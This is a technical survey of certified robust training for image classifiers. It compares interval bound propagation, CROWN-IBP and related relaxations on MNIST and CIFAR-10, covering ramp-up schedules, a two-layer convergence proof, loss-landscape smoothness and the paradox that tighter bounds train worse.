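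Adversarial training depends much less on a ramp-up. On the same dataset at the same radius, Liu and colleagues' full-width LeNet reached 91% adversarial accuracy with a constant ε. The two experiments used different networks and measured different kinds of accuracy, but those differences probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between 91% and a constant guess.

On MNIST, the warm-up took 2,000 of the 60,000 updates and the ramp-up took 10,000. On CIFAR-10, they took 5,000 and 50,000 of the 100,000 updates, so more than half of training came before ε reached its target. Gowal and colleagues wrote that ε needs careful scheduling mainly because the intervals explode in larger networks, and they suggested using tighter bounds early in training.

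### Starting from tighter bounds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, put that suggestion into practice. They report that training purely on IBP bounds frequently diverges. Their method, CROWN-IBP, trains on a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

Both bounds are valid, so any mixture of them with β between 0 and 1 is valid too, and the resulting loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In most of the experiments, β falls linearly from 1 to 0 while ε rises.

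The CROWN-IBP bound is usually tighter than the IBP bound at the start of training because its backward pass takes absolute values only once, at the input, while IBP takes them in every layer. The backward pass multiplies the signed weight matrices together first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The cancellation is incomplete because the upper line for an unstable ReLU contains a constant, −ul/(u − l), where u and l are the IBP bounds on the ReLU's input. For an interval from −r to r, the constant is r/2. Wide intermediate intervals therefore loosen the CROWN-IBP bound as well, and Zhang and colleagues still raise ε gradually.

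Zhang and colleagues use the β schedule to return to IBP because linear relaxation seemed to restrict the network too much at large ε. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the norm of its second-layer weights. Under CAP, which is equivalent to DeepZ, the norm did not grow, and it began to fall at about ε = 0.2, as certified accuracy dropped. Under CROWN-IBP, it kept growing. The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and they offer over-regularisation as a conjecture. Lee and colleagues later explained the schedule by the smoothness of the loss instead.

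For their largest network, Zhang and colleagues tried three κ schedules with each method. The best certified accuracies were:

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 85.20% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 (β stays at 1) | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.19% | 33.06% |

In the first and third rows, both methods minimise the same kind of loss on the same network once the ramp-up ends. CROWN-IBP's advantage there suggests that plain IBP training failed to find better weights, which would be a problem with the optimiser rather than with the objective or the network. Confirming this would require comparing the final certified losses on the training set, because the path of training can also affect how well a network does on new images.

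Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the ramp-up, from 10 to 60 epochs (passes through the training images) on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10, across 35 small and medium-sized architectures. CROWN-IBP did better at every length. When the loss contained no clean term, plain IBP did not converge reliably on short schedules.

The best IBP result on CIFAR-10, reported by Gowal and colleagues, was 31.56% certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, certified with IBP. Zhang and colleagues, who corresponded with them, note in the same paper that this run added an adversarial loss from PGD, and that certified accuracy without it was 26.48%.

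### Changing the network as well as the schedule

Shi and colleagues tried to remove the causes of the bad start so that a shorter schedule would suffice. They made three changes.

They first drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. Every width in the table above would then stay at 0.063 on average. But such small weights also shrink the actual values. In a layer with 576 inputs per neuron, the typical value falls to about 7% of its size in the previous layer. Shi and colleagues note that this may harm the early phase, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary training.

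Their second change was to put batch normalization after every layer, where earlier work had left it out of some or all layers. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each neuron using the mean and standard deviation of the clean values, which restores the strength of the signal. But it rescales the intervals by the same factor, so before the first update it largely cancels the effect of smaller initial weights on the interval widths passed from layer to layer.

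In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio between the last layer's interval widths and the input's was 11.56 with the new initialisation and 16.29 without it, roughly a hundredfold difference in the ratio if the logarithm is natural. A few epochs later, the values were 11.24 and 11.90. The gap may have narrowed because the optimiser, Adam, takes steps whose size depends little on the gradient's, so it changes small weights by a larger proportion.

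IBP training tends to switch ReLUs off because a ReLU that is always off contributes an interval of zero width, and the network loses capacity as a result. Batch normalization also counteracts this by shifting the intervals towards zero. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the other two changes in place, adding batch normalization reduced the share of ReLUs that were always off from 91% to 76% and raised the share that were always on from 7% to 21%. Certified accuracy rose from 30.09% to 34.42%. Shifting alone and rescaling alone each gave part of the gain.

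The third change adds two penalties during the warm-up and ramp-up. One applies when a layer's average width exceeds twice the width of the input. The other applies when always-on and always-off units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance. The weight on both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final phase minimises the plain IBP loss.

An ablation on CIFAR-10, with 160 epochs of training in each run, separates the contributions:

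| Changes to plain IBP training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.57% |
| Full batch normalization | 32.99% |
| Full batch normalization, new initialisation | 32.37% |
| Full batch normalization, both penalties | 33.66% |
| All three changes | 34.42% |

Batch normalization gave the largest single gain, and the new initialisation helped only together with the penalties. Larger initial weights gave slightly worse results. Plain IBP with full batch normalization fell from 32.99% to 31.93% with Kaiming initialisation, a standard method whose growth factors are more than twice those in the first table.

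If wide intervals and dead units cause the trouble, the remedies should help less where the bounds are already tighter. Shi and colleagues found this with CROWN-IBP. Batch normalization raised its certified accuracy from 31.98% to 33.07%, but the new initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference. Even without the penalties, about 19% of its ReLUs were always on.

### Number of steps and cost per step

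Certified training can be slow because each update takes a long time or because it needs many updates, but a single IBP update is quick. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for CAP, even with an approximation to speed it up. They used the same learning-rate schedule for IBP and adversarial training, so IBP finished in less than half the time.

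CROWN-IBP's backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass for every class. A later version by Xu and colleagues (2020), which Shi and colleagues used, removes that factor through loss fusion. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, one epoch took 30 seconds with ordinary training, 55 with IBP, 64 with IBP and the penalties, and 79 with this version of CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP needs the extra time only during the ramp-up, because β is 0 afterwards.

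The published schedules differ far more than these compute requirements do. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with total times converted to GPU-hours from Shi and colleagues' figures. The networks in the first three rows differ slightly from those in the last three.

| Method | Total epochs | Ramp-up epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with added PGD loss (Gowal and colleagues) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 45 | 31.56% |
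| CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 101 | 33.06% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (Xu and colleagues) | 2,000 | 800 | 58 | 33.38% |
| IBP, full batch normalization | 160 | 80 | 2.4 | 32.99% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, full batch normalization | 160 | 80 | 3.0 | 30.33% |
| All three changes (Shi and colleagues) | 160 | 80 | 2.6 | 34.42% |

Plain IBP with full batch normalization came within half a point of the long CROWN-IBP runs with a small fraction of the computation. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than IBP on the short schedule, so tighter bounds at the start did not make up for fewer epochs.

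However, the schedules differ less in updates than in epochs. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,600 images on CIFAR-10, so their 3,200 epochs came to 100,000 updates. Shi and colleagues used batches of 128, so their 160 epochs came to about 62,500. Their schedule was 20 times shorter in epochs but only 1.6 times shorter in updates. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 60,000 updates for Gowal and colleagues and about 16,500 for Shi and colleagues. Much of the saving on CIFAR-10 comes from processing fewer images per update, so the epoch counts overstate the evidence that IBP inherently needs a very large number of steps.

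The ramp-up also matters less at small radii. Shi and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, for 80 epochs in total, with a ramp-up of either 10 or 20 epochs. At ε = 1/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy under plain IBP was 17.08% with the 10-epoch ramp-up and 17.16% with the 20-epoch one.

### A convergence proof for two layers

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave what they describe as the first proof that IBP training can converge. It concerns a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs and two classes, labelled 1 and −1:

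f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum over r of aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x)

Each aᵣ is randomly set to 1 or −1. Only the weights wᵣ are trained, and they start as independent standard normal numbers. The loss is the logistic loss on IBP's lower bound for the margin, summed over N training examples with d coordinates each. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also assumes that no allowed perturbation can make two training examples point in the same direction.

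Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − p, IBP certifies every training example after a finite time, provided that ε is small enough and the network wide enough. Leaving out constants, the conditions are

ε < p²λ² / (d^2.5 N⁴)

m > [d^1.5 N⁴ / (p²λ² − ε d^2.5 N⁴)]²

where λ is a positive number that depends on the data and on ε. The theorem as printed has N³ in the first condition and a plus sign and an extra factor in the second, but these forms follow from the last inequality in the proof. A further limit on ε, usually weaker, ensures that few units switch on or off.

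The proof follows the certified margins through training. How fast one example's margin changes depends on the inner products between its gradient and those of all the examples. These inner products form an N × N matrix, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of its average over random initial weights. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of the actual matrix stays above λ/2, no combination of the examples is stuck, and the loss L after time t satisfies

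L(t) ≤ L(0) × exp(2L(0)) × exp(−λt/2)

This is a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the loss falls by a constant proportion per unit of time.

While the weights have moved only a little, few ReLUs have changed state, so the matrix stays close to its initial value. In a wide network each neuron moves slowly, by at most Nt/√m after time t, so the bound on the loss holds for a period proportional to √m. Training succeeds if the total loss falls below ln 2 within this period, because every example then has a positive certified margin. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the initial loss L(0).

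In ordinary training, L(0) does not grow with the width, so a wide enough network always allows enough time. For IBP training, Wang and colleagues bound L(0) by a term of order N√m·dε/p plus one of order N/p. The √m appears because IBP adds up the absolute uncertainty of all the hidden units, as in the first table. Widening the network therefore increases both the time available and the time the proof requires. If ε is too large, the required time grows faster than the available time, and no width satisfies the condition.

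The effect of an attack on the same network does not grow this way, because the slope of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum of signed terms whose typical size does not depend on m. When ε is so small that few units switch, a direct calculation shows that IBP lowers the initial margin by about √(m/2) times as much as the worst actual perturbation does, or about 200 times as much at a width of 80,000.

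Comparable proofs exist for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2019) and another paper from 2020 for the result that wide networks trained with PGD can reach a worst-case loss close to zero, with nearly optimal attacks. Those proofs rely on one concrete perturbation per example, so they do not carry over to IBP, whose bounds for different neurons generally do not correspond to any single input. Feng and Paudice's result for linear classifiers covers both kinds of training, so the difference in the starting loss appears only once the network has a hidden layer. This difference explains a limit in one proof for IBP, but it does not show that adversarial training converges at radii where IBP training cannot.

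The theorem covers only extremely small radii. For 100 images of MNIST's size (d = 784), with p = 0.1, λ = 1 and constants left out, the first condition requires ε below 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Experiments on MNIST use values up to 0.4. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem implies nothing about larger ε.

Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to distinguish twos from fives in MNIST, using SGD for 70 epochs with a constant ε. At equal width, IBP training had a higher training error than ordinary training. At ε = 0.04, the error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii it came close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing. They suspect that λ becomes very small at large ε. The pattern agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't show whether better weights existed. Deeper convolutional networks trained with a ramp-up certify more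 than 80% of test digits at ε = 0.4 on all ten classes, so the high error here may be due to the constant radius, the shallow network or both.

The proof does not address depth, the main source of trouble in practice. With one hidden layer, the intervals avoid the repeated multiplication that made them 150,000 times wider in CNN-7. Gradient flow also removes the risk that a step of finite size overshoots on a steep loss. The result concerns only training examples, and the theorem keeps ε constant, although Gowal, Zhang, Shi and their colleagues all raise it gradually. Wang and colleagues leave deeper networks and ε schedules to future work.

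## Learning curves on CIFAR-10: interval bounds against tighter linear bounds

The growth of IBP's intervals explains why its training needs a gradual start, but not why it often outperforms methods with much tighter bounds. To investigate why, Lee and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with several certified losses and measured how smooth each loss landscape was during training. They did not compare these methods with adversarial training.

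### Four runs at one radius

The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of deep neural networks to adversarial attack* (Lee, 2021), gives the settings. The network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers and is trained with Adam. After 10 warm-up epochs of ordinary training, ε rises linearly to 8/255 at epoch 130 and stays there until epoch 200. The four runs use IBP, CAP, CROWN-IBP (with β fixed at 1, so that IBP's own bound on the margin never enters the loss), and a new method that Lee and colleagues designed to be both tight and smooth.

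| Training method | Training loss early in the ramp-up | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.64 | 73.19% |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | 1.20 | 75.82% |
| CAP | 0.85 | 73.91% |
| New method | 1.20 | 70.92% |

The test errors must be verified errors, because the clean errors in similar runs are more than ten points lower. Early in the ramp-up, IBP has the loosest bounds and the highest loss. By the end, it has a lower test error than both CAP and CROWN-IBP, although the difference from CAP is only 72 of the 10,000 test images.

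All four losses can rise during the ramp-up even while the weights improve, because the objective becomes harder as ε grows. A larger ε allows every change to the input that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case loss at fixed weights cannot fall. In the toy network with weight a, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − ε − aε. With a = 1 and ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. If training halves a while ε doubles to 0.4, the margin drops to −0.1 and the loss rises to 0.74. The loss would have risen to 0.85 if a had stayed at 1.

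A rising curve before epoch 130 is therefore no sign of failure. Two methods are also hard to compare at the same epoch and ε, because a lower loss may come from better weights or from a tighter bound on equally good weights.

### Three measures of roughness

Lee and colleagues took three measurements during training to find out why the order changed. The first is loss variation, a measure from Santurkar and colleagues. It is the range of losses along the gradient, taken here over ten steps of up to five times the learning rate. CAP uses random projections to save memory, so they held the random numbers fixed while measuring its loss variation. The other two measurements are the Euclidean and cosine distances between the gradients before and after an update, with both gradients taken at the current ε. The cosine distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right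 angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The loss variation stayed small throughout training for IBP but was large for CAP and CROWN-IBP. Successive gradients differed most for CAP early in the ramp-up and for CROWN-IBP in the middle, when ε was around 4/255. The new method's loss landscape was about as smooth as IBP's. Lee and colleagues conclude that tight bounds help early on, when ε is small, but that the rough landscape hinders training as ε grows.

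The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because CAP's gradients were least stable in the phase when its loss was lowest, and CAP still finished ahead of CROWN-IBP.

The measurements also depend on factors other than roughness. Over a short distance, the loss changes by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient, even if the loss is linear. A method with large gradients therefore has a high loss variation whether or not its landscape is rough. The cosine distance does not have this problem. But all three measurements are taken along each method's own training path, so by mid-training they describe different losses at different weights. Evaluating every loss at the same weights would separate the effect of the bound from the effect of the weights each method has reached.

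Another difficulty is that ε keeps changing, so the measurements describe the loss that training is minimising at that moment, while the goal is a low loss at 8/255. Lee's thesis addresses this by plotting the loss and the gradient difference at the target radius throughout the ramp-up. Methods with smaller gradient differences also reduced the target loss more effectively. However, the plots have logarithmic scales that run up to about a million, and a network with very wide bounds will usually have both a very large loss and very large gradients. The loss and the gradient difference would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if roughness did not slow training.

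The thesis also examines the loss landscape between trained networks. Lee connected pairs of networks by a curve with one adjustable control point, and trained that point to keep the loss along the curve low. Between the CROWN-IBP and IBP networks, the CROWN-IBP loss had a barrier, meaning it rose above its value at both ends, while the IBP loss did not. Lee takes this as a sign that training on the CROWN-IBP loss cannot easily reach the weights that IBP finds. But between the IBP network and the new method's network, both methods' losses had a barrier, although both looked smooth during training. A search over such simple curves can also miss a barrier-free path.

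### How curvature limits a step

Lee and colleagues support the measurements with two theorems. The first concerns a step taken at the current radius and its effect on the loss L at the target radius. Let g be the gradient that training follows, G the gradient of the target loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss at a suitable point along the step. Moving the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, changes the target loss by

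−η(G·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

If G·g and gᵀHg are both positive, this is a parabola in η with its lowest point at η* = (G·g)/(gᵀHg), where the loss has fallen by (G·g)²/(2gᵀHg). Any step between about 0.29η* and 1.71η* achieves at least half of that fall. The theorem rewrites this as

new loss ≤ old loss × [1 − (μ/2) cos²φ / ‖Hu‖]

Here u is the unit vector along g, φ is the angle between g and G, and μ is at most ‖G‖²/(2L). Greater curvature reduces both the best step size and the guaranteed progress per step. A fixed learning rate is then more likely to fall outside the range the theorem covers.

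The theorem's guarantee also depends on the angle between the gradients at the current ε and the target ε. If they are at right angles, the theorem does not guarantee any progress. Lee and colleagues concentrate on the curvature, which they estimate from the change in the gradient. In their slides, they divide this change by the step length, as the estimate requires, but they plot the undivided change. The omission probably matters less with Adam, whose steps have similar lengths whatever the size of the gradient, than it would with plain gradient descent, the only method the theorem covers.

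### Why the slope of the bound might matter

The second theorem connects the change in the gradient to the bounding method. A linear relaxation encloses the margin with a linear function of the input, g·x + c, where g now stands for the vector of slopes. Both g and c depend on the weights. When the weights move from θ₁ to θ₂, the theorem limits the change in the loss gradient to the average over the data of the largest value, across classes, of

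2ε‖∇g‖ + M‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

Here ∇g is the derivative of the slopes with respect to the weights, M is an upper bound on the size of the inputs, and K combines the constants for c and for the class probabilities.

The proof resembles Liu and colleagues' argument for adversarial training. The term 2ε‖∇g‖ accounts for the worst-case input jumping to another corner when a slope changes sign, and the remaining terms cover the change in the gradient while the input stays fixed.

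IBP uses flat lines at every ReLU, so its slope vector is zero and only the K term remains. Lee and colleagues argue that this term is small for a single step, which makes IBP's landscape smoother. The slope term is multiplied by 2ε, which is also consistent with the observation that tight methods do relatively well at small radii.

However, the theorem's treatment of IBP depends on where the formula puts the weights. Take a hidden ReLU that is always on, with input w·x + b. Its largest value within the allowed region is

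w·x + b + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

A linear relaxation computes this value from the slope vector w and the constant b, so the theorem includes a 2ε term. IBP computes the same value from a zero slope and a constant equal to the whole expression. The two bounds are the same function of the weights, with the same kinks wherever some wⱼ is zero. The 2ε term disappears for IBP only because the theorem assumes that the gradient of the constant c never changes abruptly, which is false at these kinks.

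K may also be very large for IBP in a deep network, because it then contains products of absolute weights from every layer. Like Liu and colleagues' bound, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not establish how much the gradient actually changes.

Jovanović and colleagues raise a different objection. They point out that the losses of hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP with β = 1 can jump as the weights change, which violates the theorem's Lipschitz assumptions. The theorem therefore cannot explain why CROWN-IBP was the worst of the four methods in the learning curves. They do not list CAP among the methods with this problem. Their objection is consistent with the measurements, since a loss with jumps should look rough.

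### Changing only the lower slopes

For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so every such a gives a valid lower bound. CROWN-IBP switches between a = 0 and a = 1, as CROWN does. Motivated by the theorem, Lee and colleagues varied only this slope, keeping CROWN-IBP's upper line and intermediate bounds. The more lower slopes they set to zero, the smoother the measured landscape became.

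The thesis gives the resulting verified errors at 8/255:

| Lower slope a for unstable ReLUs | Verified error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 77.60% |
| 1 with probability ¼ if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 74.47% |
| 1 with probability ½ if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 74.92% |
| 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 (CROWN-IBP) | 75.72% |
| 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 1 with probability ½ | 78.38% |
| Always 1 | 78.73% |
| u/(u − l), as in CAP | 74.29% |
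| New method | 71.45% |

These results are better evidence than the learning curves because the runs differ in fewer ways. Randomly setting some of CROWN-IBP's slopes to zero loosened the bound and smoothed the landscape, and the error fell by about one point. CAP's lower line had the same combined effect. But setting all the slopes to zero raised the error by almost two points, because the bound became too loose. The new method's error was 70.92% in the learning-curve experiment and 71.45% here, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

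The new method chooses the lower slopes each time it computes the loss. It starts each slope a at a random value between 0 and 1 and computes the derivative of the certified loss with respect to a. It then takes one step of size at least 1 in the direction that lowers the loss and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so every slope with a nonzero derivative ends at 0 or 1. Training then updates the weights using the resulting bound, which is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss.

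The step sets many slopes to zero because reducing the slope a usually lowers the bound on a rival class's lead. The lower line enters that bound with a negative weight, and the worst value of z is usually near l, which is also negative, so the product of the weight and z is positive. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the method used fewer nonzero slopes than CROWN-IBP. On the same fixed networks, its bounds were also tighter on average than those from CROWN-IBP's rule, CAP's rule or random slopes. Taking seven smaller steps instead of one gave similar errors.

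This extra calculation slows training. On one graphics card, an epoch took 15 seconds with IBP, 52 with CROWN-IBP, 116 with the new method and 751 with CAP.

Since the new method is both tighter and smoother than CROWN-IBP, its success does not show how much smoothness contributes. A test in the thesis better separates the two effects. Lee had found that CROWN-IBP made many always-off ReLUs unstable as ε grew, whereas the other three methods kept the number of unstable units small. Adding a strong penalty on unstable ReLUs to CROWN-IBP's loss reduced their number, the loss variation and the gradient difference. The smoother landscape was not enough to improve verified error, which was 76.00%, compared with 75.72% for CROWN-IBP in the table above. Lee suggests that the penalty reduced the network's capacity and did not produce a tight bound.

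### Verified error from 2/255 to 16/255

Lee and colleagues then trained the same CIFAR-10 network for longer, with 400 epochs in total and a ramp-up of 240 epochs. The table gives verified errors in per cent. The column for CROWN-IBP with β moving from 1 to 0 comes from the thesis.

| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | CROWN-IBP (β from 1 to 0) | CAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39 | 50.15 | 52.70 | 48.50 | 49.42 |
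| 4/255 | 62.80 | 64.47 | 62.07 | 61.88 | 61.52 |
| 6/255 | 68.79 | 71.04 | 67.35 | 69.03 | 66.90 |
| 8/255 | 70.95 | 75.37 | 69.97 | 73.02 | 69.70 |
| 16/255 | 78.26 | 84.42 | 77.88 | 82.07 | 77.87 |

CAP does best at 2/255. The new method does best at every larger radius, although its lead over CROWN-IBP with a falling β is negligible at 8/255 and 16/255. IBP is almost seven points behind CAP at 2/255 but almost four points ahead at the largest radius.

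Part of IBP's advantage over CAP comes from the training loss. IBP, CROWN-IBP and the new method trained with κ falling from 1 to 0, so the clean loss contributed for part of training, while CAP trained with κ = 0 throughout. The thesis repeats the other runs with κ = 0, and IBP's error at 8/255 is then 72.99%, practically the same as CAP's 73.02%. CAP has the lower error at 6/255 (69.03% against 70.82%), and IBP leads only at 16/255 (79.86% against 82.07%). At the radius of the learning curves, IBP's smoother landscape therefore did not give it a lower error than CAP once κ was the same. CAP also used batches of 32 images, a quarter of the usual size, because it needs so much memory.

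Tight bounds fail much more clearly on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, CAP's verified error was 47.85%, compared with 10.45% for IBP, and Lee and colleagues could not train a network with CAP at ε = 0.4. CAP's network was smaller, again because of memory, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the new method had a higher verified error than CROWN-IBP at both radii tested. At 2/255, its verified error was 47.89%, compared with 46.22% for CROWN-IBP with β = 1. At 8/255, it was 68.44%, compared with the 66.94% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for CROWN-IBP with β moving from 1 to 0. The new method had a lower error on clean images at 8/255, at 50.78% compared with 54.02%.

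The gap of 1.5 points probably does not come from Zhang and colleagues' choice to train at 1.1 times the test radius. When Lee tried the same factor on the smaller network at 8/255, neither method's error changed by more than 0.3 points. Training length may matter more, since Zhang and colleagues used 3,200 epochs. The two methods were almost equal in the matched runs on the smaller network.

COLT, a method that keeps CAP's relaxation but changes the optimisation procedure, had a verified error of 39.5% at 2/255, far lower than any result above. Part of the difference comes from the verifier, because COLT's figure was computed with an exact verifier, while Lee and colleagues certified each network with the bound used to train it. At 8/255, COLT's error was 72.5%, higher than the new method's.

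### Two explanations for the β schedule

According to Zhang and colleagues, moving β from 1 to 0 works because the tight bound gives later IBP training a good starting point. Lee and colleagues think it works because it gradually brings in IBP's smoother loss. In their account, training on tight bounds alone overfits to small perturbations, because the rough landscape keeps the optimiser from exploring enough of the weight space as ε grows. The gradual shift to the smoother loss prevents this.

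The two explanations are compatible, because they account for different comparisons. On the deeper network at 8/255, verified error was 70.86% with IBP alone, 73.34% with β = 1 throughout and 66.94% with the schedule. A better start can explain why the schedule beat IBP alone, and a smoother finish can explain why it beat a constant β. At 2/255, the schedule had a higher error than a constant β (52.26% against 46.22%), so a tight bound at the end of training matters more there.

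Lee also applied the β schedule to the new method. If smoothness were the main benefit of finishing with IBP, the schedule should add little, because the new method is already about as smooth as IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the schedule raised verified error from 69.70% to 71.50%. But on MNIST, it lowered the error from 9.79% to 7.84% at ε = 0.3 and from 15.42% to 13.72% at ε = 0.4. Either IBP has some other advantage on MNIST, or the new method is less smooth there than in the CIFAR-10 measurements.

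### No direct comparison with adversarial training

The paper, the slides and the thesis do not include a side-by-side measurement of the loss landscapes of PGD training and certified training. The PGD errors in their tables come from attacking networks trained with certified methods. Liu and colleagues measured the landscape of PGD training, but they compared it with ordinary training and with PGD training at other radii. Balauca and colleagues, who tested the smoothness explanation further, compared certified relaxations with one another.

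Combining the separate studies does not fill this gap, partly because they used different networks and training schedules. Liu and colleagues looked mainly at gradient size and at the curvature of finished networks, while Lee and colleagues tracked the change between successive gradients during the ramp-up. The theoretical limits in both papers contain a term proportional to 2ε, but the unknown constants multiplying it differ, so the limits do not show which loss is smoother.

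A direct test would evaluate the PGD, IBP and CAP losses at the same weights and ε, and divide each change in the gradient by the gradient's norm so that the scale of the loss does not affect the result. It would also need to repeat the comparison at weights produced by each training method, because a network trained with IBP has far narrower intervals than one trained with PGD.

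## Jumps and sensitivity in the losses of tighter bounds

Lee and colleagues measured a rougher loss for CAP and CROWN-IBP than for IBP. Their theorem assumes that bounds never jump as the weights change, but some of the tighter bounds do. In *Certified Defenses* (2021), the first version of *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues looked for the source of these jumps and tested whether they harm training. They compared certified relaxations with one another and did not measure the loss landscape of adversarial training.

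### The paradox on one MNIST network

They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations at ε = 0.3 and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they used a copy of the network after ordinary training and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, from 0 to 0.07. Dividing that area by 0.07 gives the average certified accuracy over the range.

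| Relaxation | Tightness (area) | Average certified, ordinary network | Certified accuracy after certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 10% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 25% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | 2.15 | 31% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 43% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 48% | 70.2% |

CROWN certifies almost five times as many images as IBP on the ordinary network, but 16.6 percentage points fewer after certified training. Jovanović and colleagues call this reversal the paradox of certified training.

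The ranking by tightness depends somewhat on the network. In repeat measurements on eight networks, hBox certified more than CROWN-IBP on three. CROWN always came first and IBP last.

### Better weights that training missed

The earlier theorem on strictly tighter relaxations implies that an optimiser that maximised certified accuracy perfectly would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. In practice, certified accuracy was 3.1 points lower with hBox.

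The theorem does not cover CROWN or DeepZ, because neither is tighter than IBP on every network. On the IBP-trained network, IBP certifies 86.8% of the images, CROWN 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%. Training adapts a network to the bound it uses, so a relaxation that is tighter than another on ordinary networks may not remain tighter later in training.

However, Jovanović and colleagues also certified every trained network with every relaxation, and those results show directly whether better weights exist. Their table appears to swap the headings for CROWN and DeepZ, since its figures agree with the main results only in the opposite order. With that correction, the results for the convolutional network at ε = 0.3 are:

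| Relaxation used to certify | Network trained with the same relaxation | Best network trained another way |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 86.6% (CROWN-IBP, β from 1 to 0) |
| hBox | 83.7% | 86.8% (IBP) |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | 75.4% | 78.0% (CROWN-IBP, β from 1 to 0) |
| CROWN | 70.2% | 74.0% (DeepZ) |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | 65.2% (CROWN) |

For hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, another method found weights that the same relaxation certifies at a higher rate than those from its own training, so network capacity cannot explain the whole shortfall. The same holds on a fully connected network, where it is also true of IBP. Under the IBP verifier, IBP training reached 74.0% there and the β schedule reached 77.9%. DeepZ is the only relaxation for which no other method found better weights on either network, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody was searching for them.

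The missed weights may still have a higher training loss, since training minimises cross-entropy.

### Where the bounds jump

Jovanović and colleagues illustrate the jumps with a network that has one input x between −1 and 1 and one adjustable weight w. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + w). One output adds 1 to a hidden unit, so its true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. The other output subtracts one hidden unit from the other, so it is always 0.

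The input to each ReLU runs from w − 1 to w + 1, so both units are unstable when w lies strictly between −1 and 1. To bound the output ReLU(x + w) + 1 from below, CROWN replaces the ReLU with a line that lies on or below it. For w ≤ 0, the negative side of the interval is at least as long as the positive side, so CROWN uses the line 0, and the bound is 1. When w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to the line x + w. The smallest value of x + w + 1 is w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 and then climbs back to 1 as w rises.

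DeepZ uses the slope u/(u − l) = (1 + w)/2, which gives a bound of (1 + w²)/2. This bound is looser than IBP's, which equals the true minimum here, but it has no jump.

hBox jumps elsewhere. For an unstable ReLU, it uses the same flat bounds as IBP, 0 and 1 + w. When it bounds the difference between the hidden units, it sets one to 0 and the other to 1 + w, which gives −1 − w. As w approaches 1, this approaches −2. At w = 1, both units become always-on, and hBox then treats each as exactly x + w. The two expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP cannot cancel them, because it keeps only the two ends of each interval.

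| w | CROWN, output with minimum 1 | DeepZ, same output | hBox, output equal to 0 | IBP, same output | DeepZ, same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The hBox column shows how a jump can make gradient descent move w in the wrong direction. At w = 0.99, increasing w by 0.01 would make the bound exact. But the slope there is −1, so an optimiser maximising the lower bound reduces w until both units are always off.

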